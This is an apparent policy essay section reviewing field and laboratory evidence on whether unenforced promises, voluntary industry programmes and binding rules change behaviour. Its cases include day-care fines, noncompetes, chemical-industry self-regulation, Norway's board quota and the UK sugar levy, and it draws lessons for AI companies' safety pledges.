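Field experiments can show what people do with their own money, rather than with money an experimenter has just given them in a laboratory. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) studied a local church tax in Germany, in partnership with the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria. The tax is legally binding, but it was well known that the church had historically done nothing to deter evasion, so people who paid had some reason other than fear of a penalty. The researchers threatened some people with enforcement, offered rewards to others, and compared what people paid with what they owed. They concluded that a substantial amount of compliance came from people's own motivation.

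This is good evidence that a statutory duty can have high compliance without enforcement, but weaker evidence that the duty caused the payments. The church encourages people to pay more than they owe, and Dwenger and colleagues point out that some people evade the tax while others pay extra. Some people who paid might have given the church as much without the tax.

A trial with the Catholic Church comes closer to separating a legal duty from a voluntary one. In Germany, the Church collects a levy as a charitable donation, although it is legally a tax. In *Do norms on contribution behavior affect intrinsic motivation?* (2016), researchers told randomly chosen people that the levy was a tax. The effect depended on how motivated people already were to contribute. Calling a safety rule a law without changing its enforcement may therefore affect firms that already care about safety differently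 from firms that do not.

### A fine that increased lateness

The day-care study by Gneezy and Rustichini is the best-known case of a small penalty backfiring. It covered ten private centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, research assistants only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late, and dropped it 12 weeks later without explanation. The other four changed nothing.

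Averaging the study's figures across centres gives the number of late collections per centre each week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The sample was only ten centres, but lateness rose in all six that introduced the fine, and by more than in any of the four that did not. If the fine had no effect, the chance that six randomly chosen centres would have the six largest increases would be 1 in 210.

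One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that parents saw the fine as a price and stopped feeling guilty. This explanation fits the last four weeks only if we also assume that people go on treating something as a commodity after its price has dropped to zero.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they came late. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that "a fine is the worst that can happen". Parents tested this over the next few weeks by coming late more often, and saw no further reaction. Removing the fine did not bring back the old uncertainty, so lateness stayed high. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

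Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine increases lateness, and they expect that a large enough one would have reduced it. Tyran and Feld's results suggest that the effect of a small penalty also depends on who chose it. The 4-point deduction had no detectable effect on contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher in groups that had voted for it.

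### From individuals to firms

These experiments show that some people will keep a commitment when breaking it pays, but the amounts at stake were tiny. A student who broke Tyran and Feld's mild law gained about $2.70. A company that withholds a finished model may give up millions of times as much. The theory in the previous section predicts that compliance will fall as the temptation grows, but none of these experiments shows how quickly.

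The people who would feel bad about breaking a company's promise may not be the ones who decide whether to keep it. An engineer who wants to delay a release has to persuade executives, who answer to shareholders and may believe their job is to put profit first. A company's lawyers can also look for a reading of the promise that permits the release, whereas the students' rule to contribute 20 points had only one meaning.

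Rivalry also strengthens the temptation to free ride. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a free rider kept his own chips but took nothing from the players who contributed. An AI company that skips safety tests, by contrast, may win customers from a rival that ran them. Cooperation that survives in the laboratory could therefore fail between competing companies.

Other differences make pledges look more promising for firms than for students. To rule out reputation effects, Tyran and Feld kept players anonymous and had them play only once. AI companies sign pledges publicly and deal with the same governments, customers and rivals for years, so they have a reputation to protect.

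Whether the day-care result applies to companies probably depends on which explanation of it is right. A company that already treats fines as a business expense has little guilt for a new fine to remove. But the explanation based on information could apply to companies at least as well as to parents. A firm that is unsure how a government would respond to a serious safety failure may be careful because it fears a harsh response. If a new statute sets a low maximum fine and appears to rule out anything harsher, the firm's lawyers can tell its executives that a breach would cost no more than that fine.

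## Contract terms and laws obeyed although nobody enforces them

Most of the experiments above put only a few dollars at stake. Workers can lose much more by turning down a job because of a clause in their old contract, yet some do so even where no court would enforce the clause.

A noncompete is a clause in which a worker promises not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. In the United States, whether courts enforce it depends on state law. California courts do not enforce noncompetes, while Florida courts can enforce one without considering the harm to the worker. Employers use them about as often in states that do not enforce them as in states that do, so researchers can compare people who made the same promise under different laws. If noncompetes worked only through the courts, they would keep workers from moving to competitors in Florida but have no effect in California.

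### The same promise in different states

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, analysed a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to go to firms outside their employer's line of business. Both patterns appeared whether or not the state enforced noncompetes.

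In *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, a 2018 draft of the study, workers without a noncompete put their chance of leaving for a competitor within a year at 12.8% on average. Comparable workers with one put it about 2.5 percentage points lower. They had also been in their jobs about half a year longer, against an average of 6.6 years. Neither difference depended much on how strictly the worker's state enforced noncompetes.

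Self-selection could explain some of this, because if the best employers use noncompetes, their staff would stay longer anyway. But a worker who likes her job should be reluctant to leave for any other firm, not only a competitor. When the researchers compared each person's two estimates, workers with noncompetes were 3.3 points less likely to leave for a competitor relative to a firm that did not compete. This suggests that the clause itself has an effect, although it does not rule out every other difference between the two groups.

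Workers with noncompetes searched for jobs and received offers about as often as other workers, so the clause seems to have worked mainly by making them turn offers down. In about 40% of cases, they named the noncompete as a factor in rejecting a competitor's offer. However, 67% of people who had ever signed a noncompete said that none had ever affected a decision to stay or move.

### What workers expected to happen

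Workers' beliefs about enforcement predicted whether they saw their noncompetes as a barrier, while the law in their state did not. In the 2018 draft, workers who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it.

Workers whose employers had reminded them of the clause were also 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. The influence of beliefs fell sharply once Starr and colleagues accounted for reminders. Reminders may lead workers to expect a lawsuit, but employers also have the most reason to remind workers who are already talking to a competitor. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

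Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable. This mistake probably leads some of them to pass up better jobs. Telling workers what the law was changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but the unenforceable clause remained a factor in whether they would take a new job.

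The remaining effect could be a sense of obligation, but some workers may instead have trusted the contract more than they trusted the researchers. Others may have worried about the time and money needed to defend a lawsuit, even one they expected to win. The 2018 draft suggests that obligation is a fairly uncommon motive. Among people who had ever signed a noncompete, 9.3% of those with more than a bachelor's degree and 5.9% of those with less than a bachelor's degree said they had felt obliged not to join a competitor.

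### A clause the employer had agreed not to enforce

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, chose at random which workers got the clause, so they could estimate what the same workers would have done without it, which surveys cannot show. In 2023 they sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on behalf of an investment company, Firm A. The first task was to review eight résumés for up to an hour's pay.

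Some recruiters' contracts had no noncompete, while others had one on page seven of eight, where Firm A had previously put it. A third version had it on page one, with a mention in the invitation and a separate signature. The clause barred recruiters from working for Firm A's competitors anywhere in the United States for six months. Firm A had agreed with the researchers not to sue anyone who broke it, so the clause would not be enforced, regardless of what the recruiters believed.

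About four weeks after the recruiters finished, a competitor, Firm B, offered them similar work. At first the noncompete had no detectable effect on whether they accepted, even when it had been on page one. About four weeks later, Firm A sent the recruiters a reminder of their obligations, and Firm B again expressed interest.

After the reminder, 39% of recruiters who had worked for Firm A without a noncompete had an open contract with Firm B. Signing a noncompete lowered this share by about 12 percentage points if the clause was on page one and 20 if it was on page seven. Among everyone offered a job by Firm A, including those who declined, the clause reduced moves to Firm B by 36% when it was on page one and 52% when it was on page seven. The abstract gives these percentages as the increase from removing the clause, but removing it would increase moves by about 56% and 108%, because the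 increase is measured from the lower level with the clause.

The effect did not differ meaningfully between recruiters in states that enforce noncompetes and those in states that do not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the contract specified Florida law and Florida courts, so a recruiter in California had some reason to think the clause might bind her.

Cowgill and colleagues attribute the results to inattention and uncertainty about enforcement. Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the noncompete clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. In their model, a worker's expected loss from signing is the chance that the contract contains a noncompete, times the chance that the firm enforces it, times what the worker would lose if it did.

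Suppose Firm A would never sue to enforce a noncompete, but its recruiter doesn't know this. Enforcement would cost her $1,000 in lost work. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that her contract has a noncompete and a 50% chance that the firm would enforce it, her expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $100. Once she learns from a reminder that the clause is there, her expected cost rises to $500. If the reminder also raises her estimate of the chance of enforcement to 80%, her expected cost rises to $800.

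Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone who opened the page-one version spent at least six seconds on the page with the clause. Those who signed may have forgotten the clause by the time Firm B wrote to them, or assumed that Firm A did not care about it. A reminder would refresh their memory and suggest that Firm A did care.

The researchers did not randomise the reminder, so something else might have changed between Firm B's two approaches. The best check comes from 314 recruiters who signed without opening page seven, where some of their contracts had a noncompete. Before the reminder, there was no statistically detectable difference between recruiters with the clause and those without it. Afterwards, those with the clause were about 12 percentage points less likely to have a contract with Firm B. Learning about the clause therefore seems to have changed what they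 did.

Firm A later released some randomly chosen recruiters from their noncompetes early. These recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's job than those not yet released, although the firm would not have sued either group.

Surprisingly, the page-one clause held people back less than the hidden one. Experts who forecast the results had expected recruiters offered the page-one clause to be the least likely to join Firm B after the reminder. One possible reason is that the page-one clause discouraged people who took it seriously from working for Firm A at all. It reduced the number who completed the first task by 15%, about as much as a pay cut of $12 an hour would. Those who signed anyway may have been more likely to think that nobody would enforce it.

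This reverses the usual worry about self-selection. A safety pledge could have the same problem if companies signed it only when they expected not to be held to it.

Every contract also included a promise to keep Firm A's information confidential, which Firm A had likewise agreed not to enforce. About 4% of recruiters who completed the first task gave Firm B one of Firm A's résumés, and the noncompete had no detectable effect on that share. Compliance with the promise was therefore very high, but the promise's effect is unknown because there was no comparison group without it.

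The reminder may have made recruiters feel guilty as well as afraid of a lawsuit, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### A one-franc fine for not voting

Fear of punishment is a much less likely reason for obeying a law when people know the penalty is trivial. In 1951, five of the 26 Swiss cantons (the country's states) fined citizens who did not vote, usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, found that turnout fell significantly as a result.

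Funk's 2004 draft compares turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons and for nationwide changes. Abolishing compulsory voting reduced turnout by about 10 percentage points on average, or 6 when larger cantons counted for more. To test whether the one-franc fine could explain this drop, Funk looked at postal voting, which many cantons introduced during the same period. Postal voting had no detectable effect on turnout even though it saved voters a trip to the polls, so the loss of such a small fine is unlikely to have kept people at home.

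The average hides big differences between the four cantons.

| Canton | Estimated fall in turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aargau | 17–18 |
| St. Gallen | 7–11 |
| Thurgau | 5–8 |
| Zurich | 1–2 (not statistically significant) |

The evidence for a large effect comes mostly from Aargau, where turnout followed the same path as elsewhere until abolition and then dropped sharply. In St. Gallen, much of the fall came before the law changed, so the canton may have abolished the duty because people had already stopped obeying it. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, the effect in Aargau was still about 14 points, but no clear effect appeared in the other three cantons. This does not show that abolition made no difference in those three, because the trends leave little variation from which to estimate an effect.

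Zurich was also the only canton to raise its fine substantially, from 1 franc to 10. Funk suggests that citizens may then have seen the fine as the price of staying at home, as parents in the day-care study may have seen theirs as a price. She calls this speculative. Zurich had the lowest turnout of the four cantons before abolition, so the duty may already have lost most of its influence there.

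The study does not show that a duty would work equally well without a fine. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote with no penalty, but Funk did not estimate its effect, partly because citizens there might have forgotten it. The fine reminded non-voters of their duty every year, often as a line on their tax bill. In some small districts an officer came to the door to collect it, so at least one neighbour knew who had not voted. A token fine can therefore remind people of their duty and put some social pressure on them, even when the money does not matter.

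### Fear, obligation and companies

An unenforceable commitment can change behaviour because people wrongly believe that someone will enforce it, or because they feel bound by it. In the earlier decision rule, the mistaken belief makes people overestimate e, the chance of a penalty, while the sense of obligation raises m, their own reluctance to break the promise. The noncompete studies are good evidence that unenforced promises affect behaviour, but much of the effect probably comes from fear of enforcement. Funk's study and the laboratory experiments are better evidence that a sense of obligation affects behaviour.

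A company with lawyers is much less likely to make the workers' mistake. A recruiter offered an hour's work will rarely pay for legal advice about a clause on page seven, but a large company can ask its own lawyers whether a safety pledge creates any legal duty, and can afford to defend a weak lawsuit. If they advise that nobody can enforce the pledge, the company no longer has enforcement to fear, and whether it keeps the pledge depends on its reputation, its other interests and whatever obligation its managers and staff feel. The fall in moves to Firm B is therefore a poor guide to how much a pledge would restrain a company.

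When the law is unsettled and lawyers cannot rule out a penalty, a company may keep its pledge out of caution. Because the company is responding to a real legal risk, its compliance does not show that the pledge would work without that risk.

Reminders could still help in a company, because the managers who approve a product may not have signed the pledge and may not know what it says. If a regulator or customer asked about the pledge before each release, those managers would at least have to decide whether to keep it. This would help most where they had overlooked the pledge, and least where they already knew what it required and had decided keeping it would cost too much.

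## Voluntary industry programmes and corporate pledges

Most of the evidence so far is about individuals. Much of the evidence on companies concerns two voluntary American programmes for cutting toxic pollution, both dating from around 1990. Since 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from manufacturing plants above a certain size, whether or not they belong to a programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members without relying on what members choose to disclose, which is not possible for most voluntary programmes.

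### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

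*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with more than 100 management practices but no required results. Under its pollution code, companies had to keep reducing waste but not by any set amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. A member of the industry association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

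King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and line of business. By this measure, the firms in Responsible Care were dirtier than other firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards.

Because members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, King and Lenox ran another analysis that controlled for any lasting differences between firms. The estimated effect of membership was still unfavourable but no longer statistically significant, so King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. This analysis relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did.

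### Correcting for who joined

Self-selection usually makes a voluntary programme look better than it is, but here it could also make the programme look worse, because dirty firms might join for the good publicity or for advice on cutting pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using influences on a firm's decision to join that came from its other plants and had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey that comes under local pressure to clean up. The pressure may make Responsible Care more attractive to Dow, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no other reason to pollute less. If plants that became members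 for reasons like this pollute no less than non-members, membership probably isn't reducing pollution. The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, although the draft's statistical tests showed no sign of this kind of problem.

In the draft's simple comparison, members' plants had about 20% more pollution per employee than non-members' plants. Correcting for self-selection reduced the difference to 3–5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because firms that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join.

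The published article used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and found a worse effect, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of decline. The estimates changed so much between the draft and the article that neither is very reliable as an exact figure, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

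A promise to pollute less could lead a firm to pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike and so takes pressure off the careless ones. Regulators may have eased pressure on members for this reason. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's recent conduct does not trigger planned inspections, so better behaviour at the time would not by itself explain this relief. However, members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall.

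The programme has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar correction for self-selection on 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. One possible explanation is that firms had more reason of their own to follow the safety codes than the pollution code, since an accident can destroy the firm's own plant and make the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

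### When outside certification became compulsory

The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, as quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member also had to have independent auditors certify its management system.

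This change allowed researchers to test whether the programme had failed for lack of outside checks. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

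The most likely reason is that the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. According to a preliminary draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants to confirm that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. A company could therefore pass the audit with modest goals.

The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the new certification was modelled. The two studies it describes as most systematic found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, which seems to contradict the results for Responsible Care. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care members had to obtain certification or leave the association. Self-selection may therefore explain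 some of the difference between plants in the ISO 14001 studies, although the studies tried to correct for it.

Audits of AI companies could have the same problem. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a process for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but this would not show that the process ever stops a release.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 programme, a voluntary programme that, unlike Responsible Care, had numerical targets. It aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. These targets were national, and companies that joined set their own goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, point out that companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out later. The rewards were publicity, certificates and a chance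 to learn from other firms.

The programme succeeded by its own measure. The EPA (1999) reported in its final record that releases had fallen by 50% by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure against 1988 levels, 593 (76%) met or exceeded their pledges. Together, the 779 companies pledged to cut 370 million pounds and cut 507 million.

However, the agency sent its first invitations in March 1991 and measured cuts against 1988 levels, so companies could count cuts they had already made. By 1990, the 779 companies had cut their releases by 164 million pounds, or 44% of the amount they later pledged. Much of their compliance therefore came from cuts that the programme could not have caused.

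Companies that joined also cut their releases much more than those that did not, but this gap had opened before the programme began. The yearly averages below are calculated from the EPA's totals.

| | Total cut, 1988–90 | Average cut per year, 1988–90 | Total cut, 1990–95 | Average cut per year, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20.5% | 10.8% | 54.6% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 7.1% | 3.6% | 35.8% | 8.5% |

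From 1988 to 1995, participants cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%. This difference does not by itself show that the programme worked, because participants were already cutting 7.2 percentage points more per year before they received an invitation. During the programme, their lead was 6.1 points. Both groups sped up after 1990, and non-participants sped up slightly more.

This doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. Companies usually make the cheapest cuts first, so participants' cuts might have slowed after 1990 without the programme.

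Other influences on releases also changed during these years. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and allowed for self-selection. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report that Khanna and Damon found significant reductions from the programme, but that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect vanished after accounting for time effects (influences on all firms in a given year). Suppose new technology cuts every firm's releases by 10% a year, while more firms join the programme each year. Membership will then be highest when releases are lowest, even if joining changes nothing. A model that leaves out the general decline will therefore overstate the programme's effect.

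A law was also phasing out two of the 17 targeted chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane. The United States banned production of both by January 1996 to carry out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Companies therefore had to stop relying on them whether or not they had joined 33/50.

Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47%, compared with 25% for the other chemicals that plants reported to the EPA. Without the two ozone-depleting chemicals, releases of the targeted group fell by 40%, which reduces the difference between the two groups by about a third.

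The EPA did not count waste that companies sent away for recycling. A company that sent a solvent to a recycler instead of a disposal site could therefore report a cut without using any less of it.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used a stricter comparison, between plants that had committed to 33/50 individually and plants that had not but whose parent companies had joined. Across 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, they found no association between a plant's own commitment and its emissions of the targeted chemicals. They report that a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, which treated every plant of a participating company as a participant, reached a consistent result.

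Comparing plants within participating companies removes many differences between firms, but it could miss an effect. If an executive who joined the programme ordered cuts at every plant, plants that had made no commitment of their own would improve too.

Some later results are more favourable than those of the early studies. The *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect was weaker when the study measured participation by company instead of by plant. The effect of 33/50 is still disputed. The programme may have had a moderate effect, but the headline figures greatly overstate it.

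### The threat of regulation

Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts that firms will clean up voluntarily when doing so might prevent a new law. Innes and Sam found evidence that firms in 33/50 had this motive and were also trying to reduce enforcement against them and deter boycotts. Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies in which plants with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join.

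Other evidence fits the theory less well. Vidovic and Khanna report that plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, were less likely to join 33/50. The theory predicts the opposite, because firms should have more to fear from new laws where environmental groups are strong. One possible reason, suggested by research they cite, is that firms in such places are more likely to be accused of greenwashing.

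A firm may also join to please a regulator and then do nothing more, so studies of who joined cannot show whether the threat reduced pollution. The American nuclear industry is a more useful example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees partly credited the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

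INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a firm that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose business to a rival. The example therefore cannot show how much of INPO's success came from the regulator. AI, like nuclear power, has few leading firms, but they compete intensely.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes from research on such programmes that effective ones rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and also need clear and impartial evaluation of compliance. The results for Responsible Care suggest that certification alone does not meet these conditions.

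The effect of a regulatory threat is especially difficult to measure by comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members. If Congress threatens a law that would bind every chemical company, companies outside the programme also have reason to clean up. If both groups cut their emissions by 20% in response, the comparison will show no effect. Researchers would need to compare industries, places or periods where the threat was stronger with those where it was weaker.

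### Benefits to non-members

Programmes may help non-members in other ways. Responsible Care's codes asked members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. If a supplier outside the association adopted a cleaner process as a result, the programme's success would shrink the difference between members and non-members.

King and Lenox found some support for this possibility. The chemical industry as a whole cut pollution faster after 1989, and its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period they studied. Members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms that stayed out. That explanation would require the programme to have influenced non-members more than members, however. Lenox told the Duke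 Chronicle that the industry's improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

The Society Pages, a sociology website, summarises research by Sharkey and Bromley on thousands of public companies. Companies cut their toxic emissions more when an outside firm gave environmental and social ratings to more of their peers, although the size of the effect depended on competition and regulatory oversight in the industry. Because the ratings were independent, these findings are better evidence for publishing comparisons of companies than for letting companies assess themselves.

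The 33/50 figures are also consistent with benefits to non-members. Before the programme, releases of targeted and untargeted chemicals fell at about the same rate. Afterwards, non-participants cut releases of targeted chemicals by 36%, while releases of untargeted chemicals across all firms fell by 25%. The EPA's list of 17 may have shown every company which chemicals were likely to attract attention next. But the figures cannot separate this effect from those of the ozone phase-out, which also affected non-participants, and the Clean Air Act, which was imposing technology standards on hazardous air pollutants during this period.

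Voluntary codes may also lead to laws, because legislators can copy practices that companies have already shown to work. In a draft paper, Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The industry's codes may not have caused this increase. After Bhopal, legislators had other reasons to regulate chemical plants, and companies may have written codes that anticipated the new rules.

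If the codes helped to bring about those laws, the usual comparisons of members with non-members would not detect that effect, because the laws applied to both groups. By the time certification became compulsory in 2005, plants outside the programme were already legally required to do much of what members had originally committed to under Responsible Care.

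## Same goal, binding and non-binding rules compared

Neither Responsible Care nor 33/50 had a legally binding counterpart, so their records can't show how much more an enforceable version would have achieved. Company boards, sugary food, garment factories and treaties allow a closer comparison, because some parties in each field had a binding rule while others had a non-binding one with roughly the same aim. But something besides enforceability also differs in each comparison and may explain the result.

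### Women on company boards

In December 2003 Norway's parliament approved a law requiring public limited companies to have about 40% of each sex on their boards. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reports that the government decided the rules would not take effect if companies reached the target voluntarily. They had until July 2005. By then women held 16% of board seats, and only 68 of 519 companies met all the law's requirements, according to Statistics Norway figures quoted on a blog, Women in Management (2008). The Norwegian School of Economics' *Female board members lead to stock market boom* gives a 2005 average of 15.5%. The law took effect in January 2006, and existing companies had two years to comply or face dissolution.

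Teigen (2015) gives Statistics Norway's figures for the share of women on the boards of the largest listed companies.

| 2002 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 36% | 40% |

Eurofound's *Most companies fulfil female board representation quota* reports that around four in five companies had complied when the deadline passed on 1 January 2008. The authorities sent notices to 77 companies that had not, and by April every public limited company had complied.

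The share was already rising before the law took effect. If it had kept rising by 3 percentage points a year, as it did between 2004 and 2005, it would have reached 24% in 2009 instead of 40%. The binding rule therefore probably made a large difference, but timing could account for part of it. Companies had only about a year and a half to meet the voluntary target, which is not long to replace a third of a board, and the law gave them two more years.

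Some companies may also have avoided the law by becoming private limited companies, which could raise the average share of women on the boards it covered even if no board changed. The law covered only public limited companies, and BI Norwegian Business School's *Women on the board of directors* describes their number as small and declining. For example, if five public companies have boards with 40% women and five have all-male boards, the average is 20%. If the five all-male companies become private, the average among the rest is 40%.

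The voluntary period is also a test of regulatory threat, and the threat had little effect. One reason may be that the government aimed it at the whole industry. A company that appointed more women could do very little to stop the law, because more than 500 others also had to act. If the law came anyway, a company that had waited would still have two years to comply.

British companies met their targets without a quota. In 2011 Lord Davies, who led a review for the government, asked the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to raise the share of women on their boards to 25% by 2015. The share rose from 12.5% to 26.1%. The 350 largest companies were later given a target of 40% by 2025 and reached it in 2022. Public reports ranked companies by name, so a company with an all-male board could expect questions from journalists and investors whatever its rivals did.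 Davies also warned that the government might intervene if progress was too slow, and in 2012 the European Commission proposed a binding quota.

But Britain's first target was much easier than Norway's. The share of women on FTSE 100 boards rose by about 3 percentage points a year between 2011 and 2015, while the share on Norwegian boards rose by 7 a year between 2005 and 2009. At the British pace, Norway would have taken until about 2014 to get from 12% to 40%. The British government also judged progress by the average across companies, so a company with few women could rely on others to make up the difference, whereas in Norway each company had to comply.

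Attitudes to women in senior jobs were changing in these years too, and some British boards would have appointed more women without any target. Since the target covered all the largest companies at once, there is no good comparison group to show how many would have.

### Sugar in food and drink

In 2016 the British government asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals and chocolate. Companies that missed the target faced no penalty. In the same year the government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which took effect in 2018. At launch, companies paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100ml, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less.

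The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the final results.

| Product | Rule | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| Food sold in shops | Voluntary 20% target | Down 3.5% (2015–20) |
| Drinks subject to the levy | Tax | Down 46% (2015–20) |
| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary 20% target | Down 29.7% (2017–20) |
| Milkshakes sold in cafés and restaurants | Voluntary 20% target | Up 12.7% (2017–20) |

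In some categories, even the 3.5% overstates how much manufacturers changed their recipes. Sugar in sweet spreads and sauces fell by 10.1%, but mostly because people bought more peanut butter, which has less sugar than jam or chocolate spread. Total sugar sold in the food categories rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate at home more at the start of the pandemic. Sugar bought in drinks subject to the levy fell from 5.1 to 3.2 kilograms per household.

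*PHE sugar reduction results announced* (2020), from the campaign group Sustain, used earlier results from the programme to argue for stronger regulation. But the levy differs from the voluntary programme in more than enforceability, because it sets a price instead of a reduction target. A company can lawfully keep its recipe and pay, and if it passes the cost on, shoppers have a reason to buy something else. Comparing the two therefore cannot show how well a binding 20% target would have worked.

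The levy gave manufacturers a strong incentive to cut sugar. Reducing a drink from 8 grams of sugar per 100ml to 4.9 saved 24p on every litre sold. The share of sales below the levy's lower threshold rose from about two-thirds to about nine-tenths. The small fine at the Haifa day-care centres may have failed because parents treated it as a price. The levy was meant to be a price, and it was high enough to change recipes.

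Sugar is also easier to remove from drinks than from chocolate, where it provides bulk and texture as well as sweetness. Among foods with the same voluntary target, sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts, but only 0.9% in chocolate. Some of the gap between food and levied drinks would probably have appeared even if both had faced the same kind of rule.

Packaged milk drinks are a better comparison for levied drinks, because both are drinks and companies can sweeten both with something other than sugar. The government exempted milk drinks from the levy and set a voluntary target, which manufacturers beat a year early. The milk-drink figure counts only added sugar, so the percentage fall looks larger than it would if the sugar naturally present in milk were included. The government had said it would review the exemption in 2020, so manufacturers had reason to think the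 levy would follow if they did too little.

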